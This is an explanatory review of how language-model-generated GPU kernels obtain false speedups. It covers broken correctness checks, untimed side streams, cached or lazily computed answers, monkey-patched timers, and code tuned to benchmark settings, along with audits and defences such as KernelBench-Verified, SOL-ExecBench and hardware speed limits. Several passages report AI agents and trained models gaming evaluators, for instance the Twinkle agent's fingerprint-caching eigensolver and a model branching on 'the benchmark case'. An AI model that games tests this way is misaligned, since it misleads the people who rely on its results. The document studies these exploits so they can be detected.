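Sakana gave two accounts of how often the exploit occurred. In its amended report, the company put it at "a small percentage of cases". In its public statement, reproduced in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it wrote "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It also apologized to its readers in the statement and promised a revision.

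Sakana seems to have had some warning. Halfacree's original article, published before the statement, mentions that the company had discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The report cites METR's work on weak KernelBench tasks but keeps all the tasks to make comparison with the published results easier. It also says that Sakana's staff had checked the top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code.

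The amended report drops the speedups of 381 and 147 from its summary and leaves the two medians unchanged. The median was a much safer number to publish than the maximum, because a few absurd values hardly change it, while a single broken kernel can set the maximum.

The promised revision came out in September 2025 as a new paper. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they left out every task with an exploitable flaw, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the cheating kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120. (The 1.49 is not a corrected version of the February figures, which were medians from an older system and a larger set of tasks.)

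The paper also introduces robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and the model's initial state and covers the calculations used both to train a model and to run a finished one. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark. The pipeline uses language models to screen the kernels for errors before any hardware test, but this method has its own weaknesses.

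*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) still uses the old archive to compare its own system with Sakana's on 59 problems. The "correct" label was not enough to select a kernel, so the researchers reviewed the fastest one with that label for each problem. If it gamed the benchmark or just called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest, until they found an acceptable one or none were left.

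### How often accepted kernels are wrong

Three audits in 2026 rechecked kernels that evaluators had already accepted. The audits found very different failure rates, mostly because they used different criteria.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) presents twelve tests, or gates, each for a property that a correct kernel should have. Shah and Shrestha used them to audit kernels from a public collection of 8,920 training examples for kernel-writing models, though two of the tests did not apply to the audited kernels. They took 3,134 kernels from seven classes of operation and kept those with a recorded speedup, the only available sign that the collection's own evaluator had accepted them. After further exclusions, such as kernels that failed because of the software versions used in the audit, 2,638 were left.

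Of these, 62.1% failed in at least one way. The list below includes the most common failures. The percentages exclude kernels to which a gate did not apply.

| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities appear in the output wherever the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 608 | 23.6% |
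| Correct results for other array shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| A 32-bit running total when the inputs are 16-bit | 352 | 13.8% |
| Identical output, byte for byte, in five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |

To rule out overly strict tolerances as the explanation, Shah and Shrestha also report how many kernels had problems that would be failures under any tolerance, such as a crash, an output that changes from run to run, or an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN. They found 1,043 such kernels, or 39.5%.

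Most of the 39.5% comes from one gate, which puts NaNs and infinities into the input. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 turn at least some of them into ordinary numbers. Without this gate the 39.5% shrinks to 8.7%, while the broader 62.1% shrinks only to 42.9%. So the 39.5% depends on whether losing a NaN is a serious fault. A user whose data never contains one will not notice, but a NaN in the middle of a training run is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with a plausible number hides the problem. Shah and Shrestha found a mistake in one of their own models because a NaN appeared near step 250. They also argue that each kernel should treat invalid numbers as the PyTorch module it replaces does, because it was advertised as a drop-in replacement.

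The researchers also checked the verifier itself. It rejected all nineteen kernels that they had broken on purpose, and it passed seven that they had written and verified separately. It found a missing input check in one of the seven, which they then repaired. They also traced by hand 31 kernels that the KernelBench test had accepted and their verifier had rejected. Sixteen were plainly broken, eight were wrong only under a strict tolerance, and seven were outside the scope of the audit.

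The usual KernelBench test, with five inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 93.7% of the 2,638 kernels. It accepted 1,487 that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. When the tolerance was tightened a hundredfold to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed the test and failed the verifier, so a tighter tolerance is a poor substitute for more varied tests.

Not all of the broken kernels in the audit are examples of gaming. A kernel that loses NaNs, for example, may be no faster as a result. But the fault in one matrix-multiplication kernel, which had a speedup of 4.04, did save time. The kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the result of the first.

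*KernelBench-Verified* uses a narrower test. It keeps the input shapes fixed and reruns each kernel on four sets of values: the originals, and the originals multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. A kernel that fails on any of them loses its credit. On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models had written a kernel that passed the ordinary test but failed this one. Reversing the sign caught the most kernels, including the ReLU kernel with the 374x speedup.

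Some of the kernels it caught contain honest mistakes. One, written by GPT-5.5, computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct and needs only one pass through the data, but it can lose precision when the two numbers are large and nearly equal. If the mean is 10,000 and the variance is 1, the mean of the squares is 100,000,001, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 100,000,000, so the computed variance is 0. The kernel was accurate to within 0.0001 on the original inputs, but its error reached 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3.

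GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and wrong kernels explain only part of that drop. On the hundred single-operation tasks, the hidden tests lowered its average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. On tasks that chain several operations together, the fairer PyTorch baseline lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it by only another 0.03.

The third audit, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), examined 716 kernels from seven collections. It checked not only whether each kernel's outputs are right, but also whether the kernel does the work itself and whether the timing covers all of that work. It then compared its verdicts with those of six existing evaluators, including KernelBench's and Sakana's robust-kbench.

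Determining whether a kernel relies on a vendor library requires an experiment, because a kernel that does so still produces correct outputs. The audit runs the kernel, replaces the result of the suspicious library call with random noise, and checks whether the final output changes. If it does, the kernel depended on the call, and the audit then looks up whether the task allowed it.

The audit produced verdicts for 569 of the kernels. Of those that an existing evaluator had accepted, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, depending on the evaluator. Most of the failed kernels had used a library that the audit's rules prohibited, and those rules were often stricter than the rules of the original tasks. In the two largest collections, only 4% to 10% of the accepted kernels were recorded as giving wrong outputs.

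Two human reviewers were more lenient than the audit. They examined a sample of 120 kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts, under rules that allowed library calls if the code declared them openly. Their labels imply that 44% to 52% of the accepted kernels in the two largest collections were bad, compared with 56% to 71% according to the audit.

Two studies included kernels from Sakana's archive, and how many failed depended heavily on the requirements. Shah and Shrestha tested 213, all of which failed at least one gate, because some gates use 16-bit numbers and the kernels were written only for 32-bit ones. Leaving precision aside, 43 failed, 37 of them at least partly because they broke on other shapes. Only one gave wrong values at the original shape. Li and colleagues, using a different sample and different tolerances, found wrong outputs in 35 of 229 kernels and prohibited library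 use in 93.

### Better tests and what they miss

Testing several shapes catches kernels that work at only one shape, such as the 420 found in the twelve-gate audit. It would not have caught the ReLU kernel, which switches to correct code when the shape changes. For that reason, *KernelBench-Verified* keeps the shape fixed and varies the values. It also treats code for a fixed shape as a legitimate optimization, so it accepts some kernels that a test with random shapes would reject. An evaluator that has to cover every case must vary shapes and values separately, and must include new values at the original shape.

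A determinism check runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires identical outputs. The startup Wafer added one after finding that kernels on AMD chips could overflow a small on-chip memory without an error message and return different numbers each time. The check needs no reference or tolerance, but it accepts any kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as the ReLU shortcut. It can also reject good kernels. If many threads add to one total in whatever order they finish, the last digits will vary from run to run, which some users find acceptable.

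Some faults show up only when a program calls the kernel again. Li and colleagues found a kernel that was correct on the first call and badly wrong on the second and third. They tested their audit by planting twelve kernels with faulty outputs. It caught ten, but missed one that returned a stale cached result and another that worked only for a particular shape.

Hidden tests also lose their value if the tuner learns from them. The seven models in *KernelBench-Verified* each had a single turn and never saw the extra inputs. A tuner that runs for thousands of rounds and learns after each one which tests it failed can fit its code to the hidden tests, just as it could to the original five inputs. The four transformations are also public and fixed, so a model might anticipate them.

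### Proof as part of the reward

Proving a program correct for every input, as STOKE does, avoids these gaps where such a proof is possible. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) uses this approach to train a language model that optimizes LLVM code. The model proposes a new version of a function, and a formal checker called Alive2 compares it with the original. The result is part of the reinforcement learning reward, so the model cannot earn that part just by happening to pass a few tests.

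Alive2 works much like STOKE's validator. It turns both versions into formulas and uses a solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the original does not allow. The solver may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. Loops are a problem because a formula has a fixed length, while a loop can run any number of times. Alive2 therefore checks each loop only up to a chosen number of iterations, so with a limit of 8 it would miss a mistake that first appears in iteration 50.

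The trainer also has to decide how much reward to give when the solver can't decide a case. With no reward, the model learns to avoid every change that is difficult for the solver, including good ones, but any reward means the model can benefit from writing code that is too complicated to check. A proof of correctness also doesn't show that the code is fast. A model that returns its input unchanged is always correct, so the reward still needs a separate measure of performance, with all the weaknesses of that measure.

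GPU kernels are harder for such tools to check than ordinary functions, because thousands of threads run at once and may interfere with one another. Rounding also means that a good kernel that adds numbers in a new order is not strictly equivalent to its reference. A checker that required identical results would reject it, and one that allowed small differences would have to prove a limit on the rounding error for every input.

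### Why no checker can settle every case

Better solvers will let a checker handle more programs, but never all of them. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program *P*, whether *P* eventually stops.

A perfect equivalence checker is impossible, because it could tell whether any program stops, which no program can do. For any program *P*, we can build a kernel that, given a number *n*, runs *P* for *n* steps, then returns 1 if *P* has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This kernel always finishes, since it runs *P* for only *n* steps. The reference is a program that always returns 0. The kernel agrees with the reference on every *n* exactly when *P* never stops, so a perfect checker could determine whether *P* stops by comparing the two.

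The argument relies on *n* having no upper limit. A real kernel with a fixed input size has a finite number of possible inputs, so an evaluator could in principle test them all. This is realistic for a function of one 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A function of two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. The array in the ReLU task holds 1.6 billion numbers, far too many to test every combination of values. A proof can cover such cases only by using some regularity in the code, such as each output depending on a single input.

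So a checker that always finishes and never approves a wrong program must leave some correct ones unapproved. Li and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with their audit, which relies on tests rather than proof. For each of 232 tasks, a selector chose from five candidate kernels and delivered one only if the audit completed its checks and found no fault. It delivered kernels for 62 tasks (27%). Human reviewers judged 60 of these clean and one bad, and did not review the other. The six ordinary evaluators delivered kernels for between 40% and 91% of the tasks, and the reviewers judged 15% to 41% of those bad.

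## Speedups that exist only in the timing measurement

A kernel that gives the right answer on every input can still have a false speedup, because its score also depends on how the evaluator measures its running time. GPU programs are harder to time than ordinary ones because the main processor (the CPU) hands work to the GPU without waiting for it to finish, so a function can return long before the GPU is done.

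### How an evaluator times a GPU

To run a kernel, the CPU puts it in a queue called a *stream* and moves on to its next instruction. The GPU works through the stream in order. If the evaluator read the CPU's clock before and after calling a candidate, it would measure how long the CPU took to queue the work. Queuing usually takes microseconds, even if the kernel then runs for a second.

Evaluators avoid this problem with *events*, which are markers that the CPU puts in the stream along with the kernels. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. The evaluator puts one event before the candidate's work and one after it, and subtracts the two times to get the run time. Before reading the times and checking the output, the evaluator also has to *synchronize*, which means making the CPU wait until the GPU has finished.

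Work in different GPU streams can overlap, so a program can copy data in one stream while computing in another. An event marks a position in one stream, and the GPU records the event's time once the earlier work in that stream is done, even if work in other streams is still running.

Suppose a job has a 1-millisecond step followed by a 9-millisecond step that needs the first one's result. The reference runs both steps on the main stream and takes 10 milliseconds. A candidate runs the same code but moves the second step to a side stream, where it starts after the first step finishes.

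| Time | Main stream | Side stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | start event, then first step begins | waiting |
| 1 ms | first step ends, then end event | second step begins |
| 10 ms | idle | second step ends |

The evaluator reports a time of 1 millisecond and a speedup of 10. It then synchronizes, which takes until the 10-millisecond mark, and checks the output. The output is complete and correct by then, so the candidate passes even though it is no faster than the baseline.

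Making the end event wait for both streams fixes the measurement. The GPU then records the event at 10 milliseconds, and the speedup is 1. If the two steps were independent, a second stream could bring a real gain, because the GPU might run them side by side and finish in 9 milliseconds, for a speedup of 1.11. The faulty timer would still report 1 millisecond.

### CUDA-L1

KernelBench's evaluator originally timed only the main stream. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), released by the company DeepReinforce in July 2025, describes using that evaluator to train a language model to write faster code for the 250 KernelBench tasks. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as the reward. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) did work on extra streams that the timer missed. The apparent overall speedup was 18-fold.

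The evaluator synchronized the whole GPU only after recording the end event, so the synchronization had no effect on the measured time. The measurement failed because it relied on all of a candidate's work being on the stream the evaluator had given it. That was a reasonable assumption for code written by people who wanted to know their own run times.

The team tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs instead of KernelBench's five. Each candidate had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes and alternated with the reference in random order, for up to a million rounds. If a speedup was above 3, the team repeated the test on another GPU and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. These precautions reduce random error, but a stream that the timer does not track causes the same error in every round and on every GPU, so repetition makes the false speedup look more reliable.

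Li, Sun and colleagues changed the evaluator so that the main stream waits for the candidate's other streams before the end event. After this and other repairs, the mean speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42. The largest was 120, compared with 449 in the early version of the paper. The mean's drop from 18 to 3.12 doesn't measure the effect of the stream loophole alone, because the team also closed other loopholes. But a rough calculation shows how much a minority of programs can raise a mean. If the other 168 programs had an average speedup of about 3, the 82 must have averaged nearly 49 for the overall mean to be 18.

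The remaining speedup also depended on the reference. The team tried a stronger reference that used CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them with a single command, so the CPU doesn't have to launch each kernel separately. Against that reference, the median speedup was 1.20, and 147 of 229 programs were more than 1% faster.

### Answers computed later or earlier

A candidate can also return before computing its answer. Users on GitHub found programs from the same project that did this. When asked to multiply two matrices, one program returned an object that only stored the two inputs. The evaluator stopped the timer when the function returned, and the object did the multiplication later, when the correctness check tried to read it.

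This *lazy evaluation* is fairly easy to block. Li, Sun and colleagues now require the output to be a standard PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) on the right device, with memory allocated for its contents. The check takes almost no computation, but it covers only the output's form, so an ordinary tensor passes even if a side stream is still filling it in.

Other candidates compute the answer once, store it, and return it on every later call. This can produce a false speedup because an evaluator calls each kernel many times to get a stable average, often with the same input, and the timing is valid only if every call does the work again. Running the candidate before the reference stops the stale-memory kernels, which return the reference's answer, but it doesn't stop kernels that return their own stored answer.

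The caching programs in the CUDA-L1 project identified an input by its memory address. These programs should have failed the correctness test, because new data can occupy an old address and make the stored answer wrong. In a few cases, the stored answer was within the test's tolerance of the correct one.

An evaluator can defeat this version by copying the inputs to new addresses, but a program can also recognize inputs by their values. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes such a case from July 2026. Its author, Twinkle, is an AI agent that Matt Suiche used in a contest run by GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. The task was to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of batches of matrices, a standard but computationally intensive calculation. The agent's best legitimate program took 29.9 milliseconds, as a geometric mean over thirteen workloads. Its caching program took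 1.2 milliseconds and topped the leaderboard, ahead of an entry at 7.1 milliseconds.

Before timing the program, the evaluator ran it once on copies of the inputs to check its answers. The program read 256 evenly spaced numbers from each input as a fingerprint and stored the answer under it. When it found the same numbers in the timed run, it looked up the stored answer. Computing the fingerprint took most of the remaining 1.2 milliseconds. The evaluator cleared the GPU's hardware cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, before each timed run, but this didn't erase the stored answers because they were in the GPU's main memory.

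The program's answers were correct on the contest's inputs, but it would have given the same answer for two different matrices with the same 256 sampled numbers. Twinkle notes that storing answers would be a sensible optimization for a service whose clients often resend the same matrix. The contest, however, was meant to measure how fast a program could solve a new one. The entry has since been removed from the ranking.

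In another GPU MODE contest, the evaluator timed 15 calls as a group, and one program did the work for all of them in a single launch, so the other 14 calls only looked up results. According to nataliakokoromyti, a GitHub user who proposed a repair, the evaluator reported about one-fifteenth of the real time per call. Organizers had already tried copying and shuffling the inputs. That stopped programs that recognized a particular data object, but this one matched inputs by their shape. The proposed repair gives each call its own timing events and synchronizes the GPU each time, so that the evaluator times each call separately.

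An ordinary programming mistake can also produce a timing that measures no work. Lin and colleagues describe a submission to NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench that used a CUDA graph. PyTorch creates a hidden stream while it records a graph, and the submission did not pass this stream to its kernel, so the kernel ran during the recording but was not recorded. The first run filled the output with correct numbers, and each timed replay left them there without computing anything. Lin and colleagues call this a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could easily forget to pass the stream.

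### Altered timers

Python programs can replace functions while they run, including functions in someone else's code. Programmers call this *monkey patching*. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench used it to replace the function that subtracts the two event times with one that returned a low number. A kernel that did all the required work correctly but slowly could still score well, because the score no longer depended on its actual running time.

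Here the evaluator called the timing function without checking that it was still the one it had loaded. Lin and colleagues now record where the critical functions are in memory and check that they are still there after the candidate has run. This adds very little time, but it protects only the functions they record, and the candidate still runs in the same process as the timer, with access to the same memory.

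### How often evaluators catch these exploits

Lin and colleagues used a team of AI agents to produce fast baseline solutions for SOL-ExecBench. Their evaluator rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
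| Work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored output returned during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder if each submission counts under only one type. It includes submissions that move work to extra CPU threads or parallel tasks, and kernels that skip the calculation after passing the check once. Kernels that use lower precision really are faster, so they are a matter for the correctness test. Excluding lower-precision kernels leaves 330 rejections, about 8% of all submissions.

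These rates measure what the evaluator flagged, and it may have missed some exploits or rejected some legitimate programs. A missed exploit could spread, because after each round the system showed the accepted solutions to the next group of agents as possible starting points. It also had a good chance of becoming the baseline, because the system picked the fastest solution for each problem at the end. For this reason, people review every solution before it is adopted.

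Hacking rates were lower in open contests. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues examined three contests for AMD chips in which people and coding agents took part. They counted 4,889 hacked submissions among 141,800 (3.45%) before adding a new layer of checks, KernelGuard, and 152 among 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. The checks may well have caused much of this drop, but there was no control group, and the measured rate would also fall if participants switched to exploits that the checks could not detect.

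### Hardware speed limits

No program can make a chip exceed its peak speed, so an evaluator can calculate a minimum run time without trusting the timer. The GPU has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and even if it does both at once, it cannot finish before the slower of the two:

*T*(limit) = max( operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second ).

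Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. This takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion per second, the operations take at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip also has to read two matrices and write one, about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The longer of these times, 0.138 milliseconds, is the limit. A measured time of 0.05 milliseconds means something is wrong, even if nobody knows what. The lab also advises a closer look at kernels that come close to the limit, since real programs rarely reach peak speed.

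Checking results against a limit of this kind is a better way to detect false speedups than looking for large ones. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a solution's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A tenfold speedup over a poor reference may be real, because the kernel can still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows, while a speedup of 1.5 over a nearly perfect reference may be impossible.

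SOL-ExecBench builds the limit into its score. If *T*(base) is the time of an already optimized baseline and *T*(kernel) the candidate's measured time, the score is

*S* = (*T*(base) − *T*(limit)) / ((*T*(kernel) − *T*(limit)) + (*T*(base) − *T*(limit))).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. The 10-millisecond job that the faulty timer reported as 1 millisecond should therefore score 0.5 against a baseline that also takes 10. If the hardware limit is 2 milliseconds, the false time produces a score of 8/7, or about 1.14, which is impossibly high and shows that the measurement needs investigation. If the limit is 0.5 milliseconds, the score is 0.95, which looks like an excellent result. The check catches only false times that are shorter than the hardware limit. Other false times can pass, but they can raise this kernel's score from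 0.5 to at most 1.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, apply the same formula to Huawei's Ascend chips. Six kinds of unit work at once on these chips, some doing arithmetic and others moving data. The limit is the time that the busiest unit would need at peak speed under the best possible implementation. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the benchmark's 1,060 test cases. The benchmark doesn't cap scores at 1, but flags anything above it for review. (The paper describes the formula as well-defined beyond the limit, which is not always true. With a baseline of 3 milliseconds and a limit of 2, a reported time of 1 millisecond means dividing by zero.)

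Gao and colleagues list three possible explanations for a result that beats the limit: the calculated limit is too high, the candidate has exploited the measurement, or the model of the chip is missing something. The limits in SOL-ExecBench depend on the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so they may not account for legitimate shortcuts. For example, multiplying two large lower-triangular matrices takes only about a sixth of the arithmetic of an ordinary multiplication, because most of the products involve a zero. A limit calculated from the shapes alone would flag a legitimate kernel that skips the zeros.

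### What the repairs cost

**Synchronizing every stream** before recording the end event keeps the timer from missing work in other streams, provided that the evaluator waits for the whole GPU or knows every stream the candidate has created. It doesn't prevent the use of stored answers or altered timers. It also misses answers that a program computes only on request, because that work isn't in any stream yet. Synchronizing adds a small delay, which matters for very short kernels.

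Some benchmarks restrict extra streams instead. Lin and colleagues forbid them, although some honest kernels will then be unable to match a baseline that uses extra streams. They consider this a small loss because large language-model kernels usually gain little from several streams. Gao and colleagues restrict programs with several streams because Huawei's software does not yet show all streams reliably across versions.

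**Fresh inputs** prevent a program from reusing stored answers. Twinkle proposes that the program must never have seen a timed input before, and that the evaluator must never use that input again. The evaluator has to generate new data for each measurement because, even if the inputs are secret, a program could store the answer in the first timed call and reuse it in the second. The evaluator also has to compute or verify a new answer each time, which is slow for large problems. Starting a new process for every measurement also removes anything left in the program's own memory, but it adds the time needed to start the process and load the code. Neither step helps if the program does work on an untimed stream or the timer gives false readings.

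*CANN Bench* includes this defence, but the default leaderboard settings leave it off. In an optional second trial, the evaluator draws new inputs and shifts every floating-point number by 0.01. A program that repeats its answer from the first trial will fail.

SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs before each run and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes, so a program can't identify an input by its address. It also tests correctness on several random inputs and uses a language model to look for programs that recognize an input's contents. Changing the addresses takes much less work than generating new data, but it would not have stopped the eigenvalue program.

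**A timer in a separate process** is safe from monkey patching by the candidate. Running each candidate in its own process protects later candidates from earlier ones, but a candidate can still alter a timer that runs inside its process. GPU events have to be recorded in the process that runs the kernel, so an outside timer has to use an ordinary clock, and its measurement includes the time it takes to send a request and receive the answer.

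This overhead can hide real improvements. In the original KernelBench, the ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100. If communication adds 0.1 milliseconds, a kernel that is twice as fast has a measured speedup of only 1.06 (0.113 / 0.1065). The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had a similar problem with kernel launch overhead, which dominated the run time of dozens of tasks. It enlarged the tasks so that most would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task now takes 6.97 milliseconds, and with the same communication overhead the faster kernel would have a measured speedup of 1.97. A company whose real workload uses small arrays cannot apply this fix.

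An outside clock also closes the stream loophole if it runs until the complete answer has arrived, but it doesn't prevent a program from returning a stored answer.

Builders of kernel-writing systems differ in which defences they report. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compares such systems as of November 2026. It lists the timing repair and the check for lazy tensors for CUDA-L1. It reports finding no stated measures against cheating for AlphaEvolve or for AVO, a system in which an agent worked on attention kernels for seven days. Both may still have had some, and human experts did check AlphaEvolve's faster attention code. DuoDiscover, also in the comparison, searches with a substitute that is easier to compute than the real measurement, then tests the results against the true objective.

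### Timing a whole serving system

The true objective of many kernels is to make a language model answer its users sooner. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly. Its 31 kernel-writing tasks come from changes that developers accepted into PyTorch and into vLLM and SGLang, two popular systems for running language models. Where possible, the evaluator puts the candidate kernel into the original software and runs a whole model. A separate program then sends requests as a user would, and measures the time until the first token (a word or part of a word) arrives and the average time for each later token.

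Huang and colleagues argue that this defeats all three groups of exploits in Lin and colleagues' taxonomy. Work on a side stream either delays the response or leaves the model with an incomplete result. A stored or postponed answer soon causes errors, because the model uses each kernel's output in its next calculation and the data change thousands of times. The timer runs in another process, so the kernel can't replace the timer's functions. The evaluator also tests whether the model still answers benchmark questions as well as before.

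The accuracy test can catch mistakes a test of a single kernel would miss. One generated kernel added partial sums in an unpredictable order and rounded them differently from the original. It passed all its unit tests, but its tiny errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens until the model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The acceptable error depends on the model and the length of its answers, so it could not have been set in advance as a fixed tolerance for the kernel.

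This approach limits the benchmark's size and its ability to detect small changes in speed. The researchers reviewed about 2,000 code changes by hand to get 31 tasks, and each task needs its own working copy of the software. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the system's response time, making it 10% faster shortens the response by less than half a percent, while the measured speedups varied by about 1% between runs. The benchmark therefore counts a kernel as successful if both response speeds are at least 0.98 times those of the version the developers had accepted, so a kernel that makes the system 1.5% slower can still pass.

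Five language models from late 2025 and early 2026 succeeded on 18.7% of the tasks on average. For kernels that passed all unit tests, the mean speedup was 1.06 for the first token and 0.96 for later ones. These speedups are lower than those on KernelBench, but they are measured against code that experts had already optimized and reviewed, so a speedup of 1 means matching the experts.

An outside clock measures only the time between a request and its response. A kernel could still do work before the request arrives or postpone it until after the response, which doesn't affect the measured time on a quiet test machine but slows down a busy server. If the test repeats prompts, a program could also reuse results from earlier requests. The kernel also still runs on the machine whose speed the client is measuring, so the wider problem of a candidate sharing a machine with its evaluator remains.

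## Code tuned to recognize the benchmark's settings

Even when the outputs are right and the timing is accurate, a score covers only the workloads that the evaluator runs. A program that handles those workloads differently from all others can be fast in the test and slow everywhere else. Compiler vendors shipped products that did this long before language models wrote kernels.

### Compilers and published benchmarks

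Dhrystone, a small test program from 1984, became a common measure of processor speed. It copies many strings, and unlike most strings in real programs, they have fixed lengths and start at convenient memory addresses. A compiler can exploit this by replacing each copy with a short series of simple moves, which makes the result overstate the machine's general speed, sometimes by more than 30%. In 1988 Dhrystone's author helped release a version designed to defeat such compiler tricks, but it only partly succeeded.

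The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium, builds its benchmark suites from larger programs. One of them, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into other formats. In 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had given this program special treatment, and it attached a notice to the affected results, including *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023), its report on one server. According to the notice, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a narrowly applicable optimization. SPEC will publish no more results that use this optimization, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports more than 2,600 affected results.

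Special treatment of a single program can noticeably change the overall score. The Lenovo server's score of 15.2 is the geometric mean of ten speed ratios, the highest of which was 30.8, for xalancbmk. If the optimization had doubled that program's speed, for example, the server would have scored about 14.1 without the optimization.

The rules for SPEC's 2026 suites ban any "benchmark special", which SPEC defines as an optimization tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real code. The ban covers optimizations that recognize the benchmark by its name, path or symbols, or that depend on information only the benchmark could have supplied. A vendor can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up at least one independent real-world program by more than 1.75%. If the evidence is conflicting or inconclusive, the decision depends on less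 definite signs, such as whether the optimization's built-in constants would also suit a real program. The ban exempts experiments to choose compiler flags, so a tuner may search for good flags on the SPEC programs.

Database systems, too, overfit a benchmark, according to *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?* by Brooker, who works on databases at Amazon Web Services. Brooker complains that both academic and commercial systems overfit TPC-C, a standard benchmark that Brooker thinks poorly represents real workloads.

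### A search that kept the faster kernel

Vendors know which benchmark their customers will look at and have a motive to do well on it. Gallego tested whether an automated search would produce the same kind of benchmark-specific code without being asked. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs, for 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

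Each search began with a working kernel, the *seed*. In every round the model received the task description, the best kernel so far and the latest measurements, and wrote a new version. The loop kept the new version only if it scored higher than the best so far. A kernel's score was the fraction of the hardware's speed limit it reached, combined by geometric mean across the measured configurations, usually three. Any wrong output reduced the score to zero. A search lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

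Every task also had one held-out configuration, with a new input size, new parameters or differently distributed data. The evaluator scored the final kernel on it once, after the search, and never returned the result to the model. The task descriptions required kernels to read settings such as sizes from memory at run time and to work for other values. No prompt encouraged gaming, although the models had the scoring formula.

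Of the 65 searches that finished, 53 ended in a win, meaning a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations. In 37 of these wins, the kernel was also correct and clearly faster than the seed on the held-out configuration. The other 16 (30%) did not transfer.

### How the wins failed

Gallego graded the failures by their mechanism, and used one of the grades for kernels that passed the held-out test for a bad reason.

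| Grade | Mechanism | Kernels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fast on the measured settings, correct but neglected elsewhere | 9 |
| B | Wrong results on code that the search never ran | 2 |
| C | Special code for a held-out setting that the task description had revealed | 4 (all passed) |
| D | A method that suits the measured sizes or data without identifying a setting | 3 |
| Benign | No room for a speedup on the held-out configuration | 2 |

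The clearest grade A case is a kernel for *sumcheck*, a procedure used in cryptographic proofs. The kernel takes *d* tables of numbers, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The measured configurations all had *d* = 2, while the held-out one had *d* = 3 and used a different prime number in its arithmetic. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a branch with carefully arranged instructions for *d* = 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. All other values went to a general loop whose speed did not affect the measurements. The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one.

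The task description prohibited hardcoding such values. This kernel met that rule because it read *d* from memory as instructed and only then checked whether it was 2. Gallego concludes that such prohibitions do not help, because a model can satisfy the wording with code that has the same effect as hardcoding.

GPT-5.5 wrote a Fourier transform kernel with fast code for specific sizes and a fallback for all others, whose work grows with the square of the size. At the held-out size of 256, the fallback takes about 256² = 65,536 steps per transform, while a fast method takes roughly 256 × 8 = 2,048. The kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the seed in the measured configurations and 0.23 times as fast in the held-out one.

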